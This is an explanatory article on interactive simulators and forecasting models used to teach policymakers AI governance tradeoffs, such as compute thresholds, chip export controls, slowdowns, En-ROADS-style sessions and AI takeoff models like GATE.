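# Interactive simulators for teaching AI governance tradeoffs to policymakers

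## What these simulators are and which choices they put to the user

Interactive simulators for AI governance are tools and exercises in which someone makes a policy choice about artificial intelligence and sees the consequences. The choice might be a limit on computing power, a safety rule or a slower pace of development. The consequences come from a computer model, a facilitator who runs a scenario, or other people who play rival governments and companies. Think tanks and university researchers build these simulators mostly for people who write or carry out policy. The idea is older than AI policy. Armed forces have long trained officers with war games, and in En-ROADS, a climate policy simulator, a user can change a carbon price and see a new projection of global temperature.

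A lever is anything the user can change, whether a policy or an assumption about the world. In an invented example, an aide to a state senator is working on a bill that would put safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models, which the draft defines as those that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. She opens a simulator and lowers the threshold to 10²⁵. The number of companies with duties under the bill rises from five to fourteen, and the total cost of compliance triples. The bill now covers far more of the models that could help with a serious cyberattack, which is what her senator wanted. But by the fourth simulated year most of that coverage is gone, and she asks why.

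The result does not fit her mental model, her understanding of what causes what, in which a stricter number gave lasting protection. If the simulator runs on a computer model, she can look for the assumption behind the decline and change it. In a role-play, the explanation usually has to wait for the debrief, a guided discussion afterwards in which participants work out what happened and why. Even if she then understands the problem better, she may not use that understanding when the committee rewrites the bill. Researchers on learning call such use transfer.

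In July 2026 members of two House committees took part in a comparable exercise, a war game on AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026). They played American officials, while an AI agent trained on public material about American and Chinese cyber strategy simulated attacks on US infrastructure. In the scenario, China had obtained AI on the level of Mythos, an Anthropic model offered only to selected customers because of its hacking ability. CSIS, the think tank that hosted the game, announced it in *Congressional Wargame on AI-Enabled Cyber Threats to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2026) but closed the session to outsiders, who therefore have little evidence of what the members learned.

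### Simulating a policy and scoring one

A policy sandbox is a simulated setting for trying out policies. It is easily confused with a regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator supervises a company while it tests a real product, often with some relief from the ordinary rules. The EU's AI Act requires member states to provide regulatory sandboxes for AI, and tests in them can affect real customers. A policy sandbox tests a rule without affecting anyone outside the exercise, so users can try policies that fail without doing harm, but they can't be sure the same failure would happen in reality. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) makes a modest case for such trials, arguing that the simplified models are useful for exposing side effects and adaptive responses but not for prediction.

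Legislators can also get software that analyses bills without simulating anything. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) describe a program that rates how strongly the text of an AI policy emphasises five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. They calibrated it on 91 policies, with advice from 24 experts, and tried it on 883 more documents. Each goal has a weighted rubric. Under safety and security, for instance, testing and evaluation counts for 25% and whistleblower protection for 10%. Users can inspect the weights and substitute their own, but this changes only the grade a text receives, because the program doesn't estimate what the text would do. Carvão and colleagues say this explicitly, and some of the experts they interviewed warned that a law's effects depend on funding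 and enforcement as much as on wording. If the aide ran both drafts of her bill through the program, the two charts would probably look much alike, since the drafts differ by one number.

Summarising software is even less like a simulator, and it did poorly in at least one careful test. The Congressional Research Service, which does confidential research for members of Congress, tried six AI models on about 1,000 bills. Its director told a House panel in June 2026 that less than 3% of the results met its standards, FedScoop reported in *CRS tried to use AI* (2026). The test ran over two years, so some of the models were probably out of date by then. Individual offices are less cautious. The chairman of the Committee on House Administration praised one congressman's staff for building a tool that summarises bills, recommends floor strategy and drafts a regulatory impact statement for under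 a dollar a run. An impact statement does make claims about consequences, but it is a finished text, so a reader who doubts it can't change its assumptions and rerun the analysis.

A few projects are borderline cases of interactive simulators. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the best candidates, to search for policy options that balance harm reduction, cost and public acceptance. The algorithm varies the policy settings, and the policymaker receives a shortlist.

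### Where to put a compute threshold

Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer must then evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's 2025 frontier AI law sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP therefore falls under the European presumption but outside the Californian law.

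Regulators like compute because they can measure it. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out that a large training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and share. They also note that compute has weaknesses as a basis for regulation, since algorithms and hardware improve and some narrow models with dangerous abilities need little compute.

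Improving algorithms explain the aide's result. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, and it predicts what a model can do better than training compute alone. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous ability takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP this year and that better algorithms cut the requirement to a third each year. A developer then needs 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP next year, about 1.3 × 10²⁵ the year after, and about 4 × 10²⁴ the year after that, while the effective compute stays the same. A threshold of 10²⁶ stops covering such a model after one year, and a threshold of 10²⁵ after three. At this assumed rate of progress, a tenfold cut in the threshold keeps such a model covered for about log 10 / log 3, or 2.1, more years. If algorithms improve faster, the extension is shorter.

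The aide has to weigh those two years against nine more companies having to pay for lawyers and testing teams, though some of them train models that threaten nobody. Lowering the threshold again later would restore the coverage but add more such companies. Sastry and colleagues sensibly recommend leaving small-scale compute alone and reviewing the controls periodically, but whoever reviews them would face the same difficulty. Supporters of low and high thresholds often disagree less about cost than about whether compute tracks danger closely enough to justify any fixed threshold.

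### How tightly to restrict chip exports

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the limits several times. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. Supporters argue that such sales keep Chinese firms dependent on American technology and pay for American research. Opponents argue that the chips are what a rival needs to catch up.

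The case for restriction is that it delays rivals. If a rival's stock of compute doubles every year, controls that halve it delay the rival by about one year, and controls that cut it to a quarter do so by about two. Each extra year of delay requires another halving, so the last steps of tightening are the hardest. The doubling time is again an assumption, which a simulator would let the user change. Sastry and colleagues explain that controls are feasible because a few companies dominate chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that fabrication depends on.

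The same authors warn of diversion, evasion and decoupling, which a static estimate gets wrong. Tight controls give the rival a reason to build its own chips. Once it has them, the controls delay it less, and the exporting firms have lost the sales for good. This is a feedback loop, a chain of causes that returns to its starting point and either reinforces the original change or, as here, counteracts it. How fast the loop runs is in dispute, and some of those best placed to know have money at stake. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, notes that Nvidia has plenty of chip experts and an obvious interest in the rules on chip sales.

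### How far to slow development

Baird (2026) writes in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* that by autumn 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown and regulation, while Congress and the president were far from agreeing on what government should do. Baird, a former counselor to the US commerce secretary, wants Congress to set up a commission that would make its first report within six months, and she wants any solution to preserve the American lead. Those two aims conflict, and a simulator of this tradeoff tries to make the conflict visible.

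Slowing down gives researchers time to find and fix dangerous behaviour before the next, more capable model arrives. Whether a country can slow down and stay ahead depends on the size of its lead and on what its rivals do. A country that is nine months ahead and slows by six months alone keeps a lead of three months. If it was only four months ahead, it ends up two months behind. If the rival slows equally, neither loses ground. The result therefore depends heavily on an assumption about another government's behaviour, and on how much a month of extra work improves safety, which is at least as hard to estimate. The choices also interact, since chip controls can lengthen the lead that a slowdown then reduces.

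Between April 2025 and May 2026, RAND, a policy research organisation, ran 26 two-hour games about AI-driven economic crises. Its report, *Infinite Potential*, records that players found no easy answer. Speeding up AI to match China could worsen instability at home, and slowing down risked losing economic and geopolitical ground. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Regulating AI*, a classroom role-play, students acting as the National Security Council face a related choice among an international regime, federal rules and limited governance. The briefing lists drawbacks of each option, such as slow negotiations for the international regime and a high tolerance of dangerous uses for limited governance.

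### Who the users are and what they know

The simulators are meant for legislators, their staff, officials and, when a scenario crosses borders, diplomats. Serving policymakers are hard to recruit. RAND's 26 games drew former government officials, business and civil-society leaders, AI policy experts and think tank researchers, usually 10 to 16 per game. According to RAND, players in related exercises act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council and recommend a response to the president.

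Two hours is a lot to ask of congressional offices. Noveck (2025) told Congress in written testimony that it receives more than 81 million communications a year and that its committee staff is roughly 40% smaller than in 1980. Karen Donfried, the Congressional Research Service's director, told the Committee on House Administration that when an aide wants a fully cited memo at very short notice, her analysts ask for the one urgent thing the boss needs to know. A simulator has to compete for time with correspondence and with longer training. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI held a three-day *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in August, and the R Street Institute runs a six-week *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* that is openly market-oriented.

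Legislative offices are looking for help with AI policy. By the time of Transformer's article, legislators in 48 states had introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026. Hammond told its reporter that staff come to him saying "my boss wants to do something on AI" and little else. According to the article, company briefings fill the gap where independent expertise is missing.

How much lawmakers know about AI is hard to establish, but their experience with it varies widely. Otterbein, Solender and Kight (2026), in *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*, found more than two dozen members of Congress and governors who had never or rarely used AI, including the chairs of the Senate's Armed Services and Foreign Relations committees. Others use it daily, and Representative Don Beyer went back to university to study machine learning. Limited access is one reason some rarely use it, since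 the Senate bars its members from all but the most basic AI tools, according to KLCC's *Congress wants to regulate AI. But lawmakers can barely use it* (2026). Yet The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that staff across the Capitol already use chatbots to write speeches, prepare hearing questions and draft amendments. Kristoffer Shields and Ojobo Agbo Eje (2026) report, from research done in 2024 and 2025, that very few state legislators have any background in AI technology.

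The reporters asked about use, and Shields and Eje looked at background, but none of them tested knowledge. Senator Tim Kaine argues that he can legislate on AI from reading about it, and he may be right, since a person can chat with an assistant every day and not know what a compute threshold is. The evidence makes a knowledge gap likely but doesn't measure it, which matters for anyone who later wants to show that a simulator narrowed the gap.

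The gap also extends beyond the three tradeoffs. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, describes an April 2026 House roundtable where members asked about sensitive government data in chatbots, fake pornographic images, energy use, and whether the AI race might end in "our own destruction". A simulator with levers for compute, chips and pace is relevant to the last of these concerns but hardly addresses the others.

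### Five positions

Builders of cause-and-effect models think users learn most when they can trace a surprising result back to its causes. Many of them use system dynamics, which models quantities that accumulate, the rates that change them, feedback loops and delays. Forecasters who publish playgrounds, web pages where anyone can change a forecasting model's parameters, think many disputes about AI come down to a few uncertain numbers and that people should see for themselves which ones matter. Designers of tabletop exercises, which are facilitated role-plays such as Intelligence Rising, think governance depends on bargaining under pressure, which can only be reproduced with other people. A newer group of researchers simulates societies in which AI agents stand in for citizens, firms or officials, hoping to find evasion and resistance that the drafters of a proposed rule failed to foresee.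 Sceptics distrust all four approaches because users can absorb a builder's assumptions from a precise-looking result without knowing enough to challenge them.

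## The case for adjustable cause-and-effect models

Most adults find it hard to work out how a quantity builds up over time, even in simple cases, and system dynamicists think many policy mistakes stem from this difficulty. They use the term "stock" for an amount that accumulates, such as the water in a bath, and "flow" for a rate that fills or drains it. The water rises as long as the tap runs faster than the drain, even while somebody is turning the tap down. Rooney-Varga, Kapmeier and colleagues (2020), in *The Climate Action Simulation*, trace a common error about climate change to the same difficulty. People tend to assume that a stock moves in step with its inflow, so they expect carbon dioxide in the air to level off once emissions do.

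If emissions stayed constant, the amount of carbon dioxide in the air would keep rising, because the world emits roughly twice as much as oceans, plants and other sinks absorb. If emissions are two units a year and absorption is one, the air gains one unit every year. To hold the amount steady, the world would have to cut emissions by half.

AI policy also involves stocks, such as a backlog of safety reviews. Suppose a regulator receives 40 new models a year and has the staff to examine 30. If legislators try to control the backlog by capping submissions at 40, it will still grow by ten models a year. It will shrink only if they push submissions below 30 or pay for more examiners. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to control because nobody can recall the copies. Their stock has hardly any outflow, so halving the number of dangerous releases only halves the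 speed at which they accumulate.

People also underestimate how long a stock takes to fill or drain, and legislators who make this mistake seldom find out. By the time a rule has had its effect, other laws have passed, the economy has changed and the legislator may have left office. System dynamics addresses this by having people predict what a policy will do, try it on a model and see the result at once. A computer can simulate a century of climate change in a fraction of a second, and users can repeat the experiment as often as they like, which nobody can do with the actual climate.

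Much of the argument for adjustable models rests on having participants make predictions, a step that is easy to skip. *Designing for impact* (Kapmeier, Jones and Sterman, 2026) describes sessions in which participants say what they expect before anyone runs the scenario, and then discuss why the result differs. A participant who has just told the room that solar subsidies will solve most of the problem has to explain why they didn't, whereas someone who only watches a line move can agree with any result.

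### From a slider to a temperature

Kapmeier, Jones and Sterman work on En-ROADS, the best-developed simulator of this kind. It models energy and climate, so its record applies to AI governance only by analogy. Climate Interactive develops it with Ventana Systems, MIT's business school and the University of Massachusetts Lowell.

The main screen shows a set of sliders, a graph of the world's energy sources and a graph of expected temperature up to 2100. One edition of the *En-ROADS User Guide*, by Chikofsky, Johnston and colleagues, lists 18 levers. Most are policies, such as taxing coal, pricing carbon, electrifying transport or protecting forests. The list also includes population growth and economic growth, so a user who thinks the economic forecast is too optimistic can change it in the same way as a tax.

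An accounting rule, the Kaya identity, connects the levers to emissions:

CO₂ from fossil fuels = population × GDP per person × energy used per unit of GDP × CO₂ per unit of energy

If the population grows by a quarter and income per person doubles by 2100, those changes together multiply emissions by 2.5. The product of the last two terms then has to fall to 40% of its present value just to keep emissions constant, which would not stop the warming.

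Suppose a user raises the subsidy for renewable energy to its maximum and predicts a large fall in temperature. Wind and solar power become cheaper and investors order more of them, but developers need time to get permits and build, and coal plants keep running in the meantime. In the version that Rooney-Varga and colleagues describe, an average coal plant takes six years to build and lasts for 30, and its owner doesn't close it early unless a policy forces the closure or raises the plant's costs. If the world stopped building coal plants today and existing plants were spread evenly across all ages, a third would still be running in 20 years.

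Cheaper energy leads people to use more of it. Climate Interactive's *En-ROADS Dynamics* gives this feedback as one reason clean energy subsidies cut emissions less than the simulator's users expect. Renewable power helps the climate only where it replaces coal, oil or gas, and some of the new supply meets new demand instead. A carbon price, by contrast, makes energy more expensive, so people use less.

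The model then adds the year's emissions to the carbon dioxide already in the air and calculates the warming. Its climate equations come from C-ROADS, an older simulator that outside experts reviewed. The calculation takes less than a tenth of a second, so the temperature line moves while the user is still moving the slider. If the line drops less than she predicted, she can open the graphs of coal use and energy demand to see why. Kapmeier and colleagues count about 250 adjustable parameters and 180 graphs beneath the top layer of the interface, and the developers publish the equations.

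The developers made the model this fast by simplifying it. Climate Interactive's *En-ROADS Technical Reference* describes a model that treats the world as one unit, so a user can't see what a carbon price would do to Poland. To check that the simplification does not seriously distort the results, the developers fit the model to historical data and compare its projections with those of larger climate and energy models. They continue this work, and Climate Interactive's *En-ROADS Model Version History* records a recent update that added the International Energy Agency's 2026 figures.

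These checks are a large part of why En-ROADS is worth taking seriously, but a modeller of AI governance can't copy them. Energy statistics go back many decades, while laws on the most capable AI models are a few years old at most. En-ROADS now covers AI, apparently as a source of electricity demand. Climate Interactive's *En-ROADS modell-versjoner*, the Norwegian version history, mentions modelling changes for data centres and AI and a new comparison graph of data centre electricity use.

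### Negotiating in front of the model

A user working alone with the sliders can look for a mix of policies that holds warming below 2 °C, but participants in the Climate Action Simulation also have to persuade each other. They divide into six delegations: conventional energy companies, renewable energy companies, officials who regulate energy efficiency, landowners and farmers, officials who set a carbon price, and the Climate Hawks, who lead the climate movement. The facilitator plays a senior UN official and opens with the business-as-usual projection, which was 4.2 °C of warming by 2100 in the version Rooney-Varga and colleagues describe.

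Each delegation spends 15 to 20 minutes reading its brief and planning, then about as long lobbying the others if time allows. A speaker from each has two minutes to defend its proposal, someone writes the pledges on a board, and the facilitator enters them into En-ROADS. As part of the lesson, the fossil-fuel delegation gets sweets to bargain with, which represent its wealth. The Climate Hawks can't enter any decision into the model, so they get large sheets of paper and markers for a protest.

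The first round of pledges usually misses the target by a wide margin. When participants want to know what went wrong, the facilitator explains the stocks. Carbon dioxide is still accumulating, and the old power plants have not yet worn out. In the second round, two or three members of each delegation test ideas on En-ROADS while their colleagues negotiate. If the pledges still fall short, the group bargains from its seats until the projected temperature meets the target.

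In the debrief, which takes 30 to 60 minutes, the facilitator reruns the participants' decisions one at a time to show how much each contributed, and asks what they might do differently in their own lives or work. Rooney-Varga and colleagues write that this discussion leads participants to conclude that no single policy is enough. Climate research supports that conclusion well, but in a field with less settled science, a facilitator who has decided on the conclusion in advance could easily teach something false.

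Kapmeier and colleagues report that by December 2025 more than 472,000 people in 183 countries had attended sessions with En-ROADS or C-ROADS, including over 23,000 leaders from government, business and civil society. These figures don't measure what participants learned. Surveys before and after the Climate Action Simulation found gains in knowledge, mainly among students, but they can't separate the effect of the software from that of the bargaining or the facilitator. Kapmeier and colleagues leave for future research the hypothesis that good design, through facilitated sessions, leads to learning and action.

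A few groups use the method closer to real decisions. The wiki page *En-ROADS in Korea's 2026 Climate Citizens' Assembly* describes South Korea's first national assembly of this kind, which has 180 deliberating members. In breakout groups, members propose policies such as an earlier end to coal, and facilitators run each one on a shared screen. Citizens who will recommend real policies have more reason than students to question the model, although the facilitator still controls the sliders.

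### What the plastics negotiators needed

Government negotiators are a harder audience. *Using Game Design to Inform a Plastics Treaty*, by Pottinger, Biyani and colleagues, describes a simulator for the UN talks on plastic pollution, another subject outside AI. Users combine policies and see how much plastic waste the world would produce. The team showed the tool to government delegations at events around two negotiating sessions and at the UN Environment Assembly.

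The team first had to get officials to use the controls. The facilitators explained the science and the purpose of the tool, then gave what they call "permission to play", an explicit invitation to try out one's own ideas. Officials learn the tool from its first screen, which shows a business-as-usual projection and a few broad policy controls. The facilitators decided against a written tutorial because it would treat experienced negotiators as beginners, and its worked examples would steer people toward particular policies.

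The facilitators also learned to show less. Early presentations went through every feature, but later ones opened on the overview and didn't mention the details tab, which can show up to 90 views, until somebody asked a question that led there. A legislative aide with twenty minutes would probably prefer this order too, since she wants to know whether the threshold matters before seeing the assumptions about chip prices.

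Negotiators kept proposing policies that the tool lacked. The team had written the policy rules in a small, purpose-built programming language, and the rules were short enough to display on screen, so a facilitator could rewrite one during the conversation. When the negotiating text changed, the team sometimes added a new policy within 24 hours. An AI simulator would need something similar. If a committee member asks what happens when the law exempts university laboratories and the answer takes three weeks, the committee may already have voted.

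The launch version gave no measure of uncertainty. After experts asked about this, the team added a Monte Carlo feature, which runs the model many times with assumptions drawn at random from plausible ranges and shows the spread of results. A delegate can then see whether one package beats another nearly always or only under favourable assumptions.

Pottinger and colleagues could have let their software search for the best package, but they chose not to. They argue that it would be contradictory to invite negotiators to contribute their expertise and then hand them the right answer. The AI project that uses a genetic algorithm to shortlist policy options took the opposite approach. A shortlist saves time, but it doesn't give policymakers the chance to make a prediction and find it wrong.

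All of this comes from the facilitators themselves. They ran no controlled evaluation and chose not to record what individual delegates did with the tool, because those explorations could reveal a government's negotiating position. The site had about 13,000 page views a day in November 2023, but the team didn't filter out bots or repeat visits. The design lessons are sensible and come from the kind of user these tools are meant for, but nobody has tested them against alternatives.

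### A model of pausing AI

AI governance also has a system-dynamics model, though a much younger one. It came out of AI Safety Camp, a three-month online programme in which volunteers work in teams. The programme's call for applicants, *AI Safety Camp 11*, included a project to model the paths to an international treaty that would pause AI development. The model was meant to inform PauseAI, a campaign group, and its allies, without assuming that a treaty was the best measure. WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues presented the result in *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, posted in June 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum where many people who work on AI safety write. They built the model for activists and policymakers to use, in Insight Maker, a website for making and running such models.

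The model has three layers. Reality covers the technology and the market, Perception covers the present and future harms people see, and Response covers the politics. Growth in AI capability causes harm, harm feeds public grievance, grievance leads to regulation, and regulation slows that growth. On its own, this counteracting loop would eventually bring the technology under control.

Three other loops complicate it. Advances in AI capability speed up further advances by improving the tools for making them and attracting investment. Better AI also helps safety research by giving researchers stronger tools and more advanced systems to study, but it makes dangerous systems more powerful too. In the third loop, which is political, activism makes regulation follow harm more quickly, while companies use their growing economic power to fund lobbying that delays regulation. The modellers think voluntary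 commitments can add to the delay by making binding rules seem unnecessary.

Every quantity in the model runs on a scale from 0 to 1. For capability, 1 means "full AGI" (artificial general intelligence), where many of the model's assumptions break down. The common scale keeps the arithmetic manageable, but it also smooths out sudden events. Harmful incidents appear as a steady rate, although in reality they tend to come as unpredictable scandals. This limitation matters because *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* ranks the speed and openness of incident response among the most powerful levers in the system. One large accident might shift opinion in a legislature within a week, and a model with a steady rate of small incidents can't show that.

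The post invites users to set a selected group of knobs according to their own beliefs. To change anything else, they have to edit the model's nodes or code. Someone who thinks companies will capture any regulator can presumably turn up the influence of vested interests and see how this affects regulation.

The main finding is that many steps separate an advance in AI from a law, and each one weakens the response and adds delay. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an incident must pass through five stages to produce a rule: people notice it, they become angry, politicians feel pressure, a bill passes and an agency enforces it. If each stage passes on 70% of the force it receives, about 17% is left at the end. Fixing one stage completely raises that to 24%. If each stage takes six months, the rule arrives two and a half years after the incident.

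WillPetillo and colleagues conclude that transparency bills such as the AI Risk Evaluation Act, though they look mild, could matter a great deal if they speed up the government's reaction to the next incident. They put even more weight on gain, which occurs when a stage passes on more than it receives. For example, the public might respond more strongly than the incident alone would justify, or politicians might act before voters demand it. In the five-stage example, raising one stage from 70% to 150% lifts the final share to 36%. A legislator could use the same calculation to see why fixing a single weak stage often helps less than expected.

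The modellers acknowledge that they lacked the time and tools for a sensitivity analysis, so nobody knows which results would hold if the assumptions changed modestly. They also acknowledge that the guided walkthroughs newcomers would need don't exist yet. They call the result "somewhat arbitrary" because a model of this size combines many uncertain and disputed claims. When the model produced an outcome that seemed implausible to them, they reconsidered its logic. This is a reasonable way to find contradictions in one's own thinking, but it means the model's agreement with their expectations is no evidence that those expectations are right.

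The builders accept this, since they see the output mainly as a consistency check and the diagram of causes as the product. They answer the charge of false precision by saying that putting numbers on their ideas showed them how much they didn't know. They say the work was most valuable for focusing their own research. That is believable, but it poses a problem for teaching with the finished model, because a policymaker who adjusts the settings skips most of the work from which the builders learned.

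### Capacity and its limiter

The post describes one part of the project, a model with two stocks that is small enough to work through by hand. Capacity, such as AI capability, grows by itself, and the limiter, such as regulation, holds it back. According to the post, capacity levels off if the gap between capacity and the limiter turns into new limits faster than capacity accelerates. It grows in a straight line if the two rates are equal, and exponentially if the conversion is slower.

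A simple pair of equations behaves in exactly this way. Write C for capacity and L for the limiter:

C grows each year by a × (C − L)

L grows each year by k × (C − L)

The gap C − L is the unrestrained capacity. It drives further growth at the rate a and leads to new limits at the rate k. Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the gap changes by (a − k) × (C − L). If k is larger than a, the gap closes and growth stops. If k is smaller, the gap widens and growth accelerates.

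Suppose capacity (C) starts at 1, the limiter (L) starts at 0, a is 0.5 a year, and both stocks change continuously. With k = 0.5, capacity and the limiter each gain half a unit a year, so the gap between them stays constant and capacity reaches 6 after ten years. With k = 1, the limiter grows twice as fast as capacity, and both approach 2. With k = 0.25, the limiter falls further behind each year, and capacity reaches about 23 after ten years.

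| Conversion rate k | Ratio k/a | Capacity after 10 years | Capacity after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.55 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 8.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6.0 | 16 |
| 0.45 | 0.9 | 7.5 | 36 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 23 | about 3,600 |

This is a sensitivity analysis, which the full model still lacks, and it shows a difference that a single run would hide. Anyone who judged the policy by its first decade would have trouble telling the rows for 0.55 and 0.45 apart, but capacity in one is heading toward a ceiling of 11, while in the other it has no ceiling.

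The amount of regulation is also a poor guide to how much control a country has. In the fastest-growing case, the limiter is about 11 after ten years, more than five times its level when capacity stops at 2. A country could have far more AI law than its neighbour but far less control if its laws always came after the capabilities they were meant to restrain.

A late start raises the final level of capacity but doesn't change the shape of the curve. If nobody builds any limits for three years and k is 1 after that, capacity grows to about 4.5 in the meantime and levels off near 9 instead of 2, more than four times as high. According to the post, everything except the ratio of the two rates affects only the timing and the height.

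That rule holds only if limits last. In these equations the limiter has an inflow but no outflow, as if nobody ever repealed or evaded a law. If the limiter loses a tenth of its strength each year through evasion, lobbying and neglect, and k stays at 1, twice the rate at which capacity accelerates, capacity never levels off. It passes 3 after ten years and 14 after thirty, and in the long run it doubles about every nine years. This happens because only a gap produces the new limits needed to replace those that wear away, and capacity grows whenever there is a gap.

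Changing the miniature model's settings would not have revealed this, because its structure lacks the outflow. This is a good example of why WillPetillo and colleagues recommend that users question which loops a model contains as well as its settings. Questioning the loops takes more confidence than moving a slider, and most legislative offices would need a facilitator to suggest it. They would also need values for a, k and the rate of decay, which nobody has measured for AI.

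## The case for forecasting models whose assumptions the user can change

Forecasters of AI progress also have to work with numbers that nobody has measured, and some publish their guesses as settings that readers can change. Defenders of these interactive models think readers learn more from them than from a forecast date in a report.

A date alone gives a policymaker little to reason with, and polling experts doesn't settle which date is right. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that in a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so it is hard to see why the second date should come 69 years after the first.

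Suppose the state senator's aide hears two witnesses. One expects AI to take over AI research within five years, and the other expects that to take twenty-five. In a playground, she can enter the second witness's estimate of how fast algorithms improve and leave everything else as it is. If the date moves by only a few months, the witnesses must disagree about something else, and she can ask them what. She can also work backwards to find what would have to be true for AI to take twenty-five years to take over AI research.

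For example, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, built a forecasting model with eight uncertain parameters and varied each one in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Changing two of them delayed the automation of AI research far more than changing the rest: how quickly software gets harder to improve, and how much more capable AI must become to take over the next share of the work. Whether research depends more on people or on computing power made little difference, because both are growing fast.

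The AI Futures Project, a small donor-funded research group, argues that forecasters have to weigh too many considerations to combine them reliably in their heads. A model shows how those considerations are weighed, and the group tells readers on its website, "If you disagree with our guesses, you can change them". But the method is demanding for readers. A partner at a European venture fund commented under the group's announcement that well-educated friends give up on the group's work immediately because of the acronyms and unfamiliar terms.

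### What the three models share

Tom Davidson's takeoff model, Epoch AI's GATE and the AI Futures Model are interactive models of how computing power leads to automation, which in turn feeds back into AI progress. All three measure AI progress by effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for gains from better algorithms, or "software efficiency". They assume that the share of tasks AI can do depends on the logarithm of effective compute, so going from ten to a hundred units counts as much as going from a hundred to a thousand.

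For progress in software they use versions of one formula:

growth rate of software efficiency = constant × (research effort)^λ ÷ (software efficiency)^φ

When λ is below 1, doubling the research effort less than doubles the growth rate. When φ is above 0, each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so companies must keep increasing their research effort just to hold a steady rate. AI can supply part of that increase. As it gets better, it does more of the research, which improves the software, and better software makes the AI more capable. Diminishing returns slow this reinforcing feedback loop, and the three models differ mainly in how much of the world they include in it.

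### Davidson's takeoff model

In 2023 Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a report on AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human work to doing all of it. Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, wrote the report's code, ran the simulations and built the website, which it describes in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

The model needs a figure for the effective compute that would automate every task. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper on Epoch's later model, gives Davidson's median as 10³⁶ FLOP. Davidson's model also needs the gap between that amount and the smaller amount that would automate 20% of tasks. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 10,000-fold gap takes four years to cross, and a 100-fold gap takes two. A larger gap therefore gives a legislature more time between the first large wave of automation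 and the last.

Those calculations leave out a feedback loop that shortens the crossing. Davidson's model divides software and hardware research into many tasks. As AI takes over some of them, research gets more labour than human scientists could supply, so effective compute rises faster and AI takes over the remaining tasks sooner.

Users of Davidson's model can enter their own parameters and see graphs and tables of the results. Epoch also published a Monte Carlo analysis of 10,000 sets of assumptions, a second version with more aggressive assumptions about the compute that full automation requires, and a basic ranking of the parameters by importance. Epoch recommends the Monte Carlo analysis above all, which is good advice because moving one slider at a time shows single futures without showing how likely each one is. With Davidson's own settings, the model predicted human-level AI in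 2040, but newer data on compute and algorithms have since moved that date forward by roughly a decade.

### GATE and the world economy

Epoch AI released GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) in March 2025. The announcement, *GATE* (2025), describes an economy-wide loop in which investment buys compute, compute automates work, automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more investment.

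Compute in GATE is a stock:

yearly change in compute = new chips − 30% of the existing stock

The 30% covers chips that fail or become obsolete. Better chip designs improve only new purchases, whereas better software improves every chip already in use. Suppose, for illustration, that export controls stop a country from getting any more chips, but software keeps improving as GATE's default settings imply with constant research spending. The country's effective compute still grows by more than a third in the first year. It peaks after about four years at nearly twice its starting level, then declines as chip losses outweigh software improvements.

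In GATE, adding compute quickly also costs more, because a chip factory takes about two years to build and start up. With the default settings, adding half the existing stock of compute in one year costs almost four times the ordinary price, and doubling the stock costs ten times.

The next formula turns compute into automation:

share automated = starting share + (1 − starting share) × progress across the gap

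GATE measures progress in factors of ten, as Davidson did. If AI starts with 10% of tasks, each tenfold increase adds 18 percentage points when the gap to full automation is five factors of ten, and 30 when it is three.

Compute for running a model counts too, because a model that spends longer on a problem can do harder tasks:

capability = training compute × (extra running compute)^(1/m)

By default m is 2, so running a model with 100 times the compute has the same effect as training it with ten times the compute. Running compute can increase up to 100,000-fold, which is equivalent to about 316 times the training compute. A developer who obeys a legal cap of 10²⁶ FLOP on training could therefore do some tasks that would otherwise need a training run of 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, although the hardest would take 100,000 times as much compute to run. The aide's bill counts only training compute, so she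 may want to ask her experts about running compute even if she doubts GATE's numbers.

Automated tasks then add to output, but the remaining human tasks hold it back, since an economy needs both. Take an extreme case in which AI does its tasks in unlimited quantity, the stock of other capital stays fixed and displaced workers find no other work. With GATE's default settings, the production formula then reduces to a simple rule:

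output multiplies by 1 ÷ (1 − share automated)

Automating half of all tasks doubles output, and automating 90% raises it tenfold. If displaced workers move freely into the remaining tasks, as the playground assumes by default, automating half of all tasks roughly triples output.

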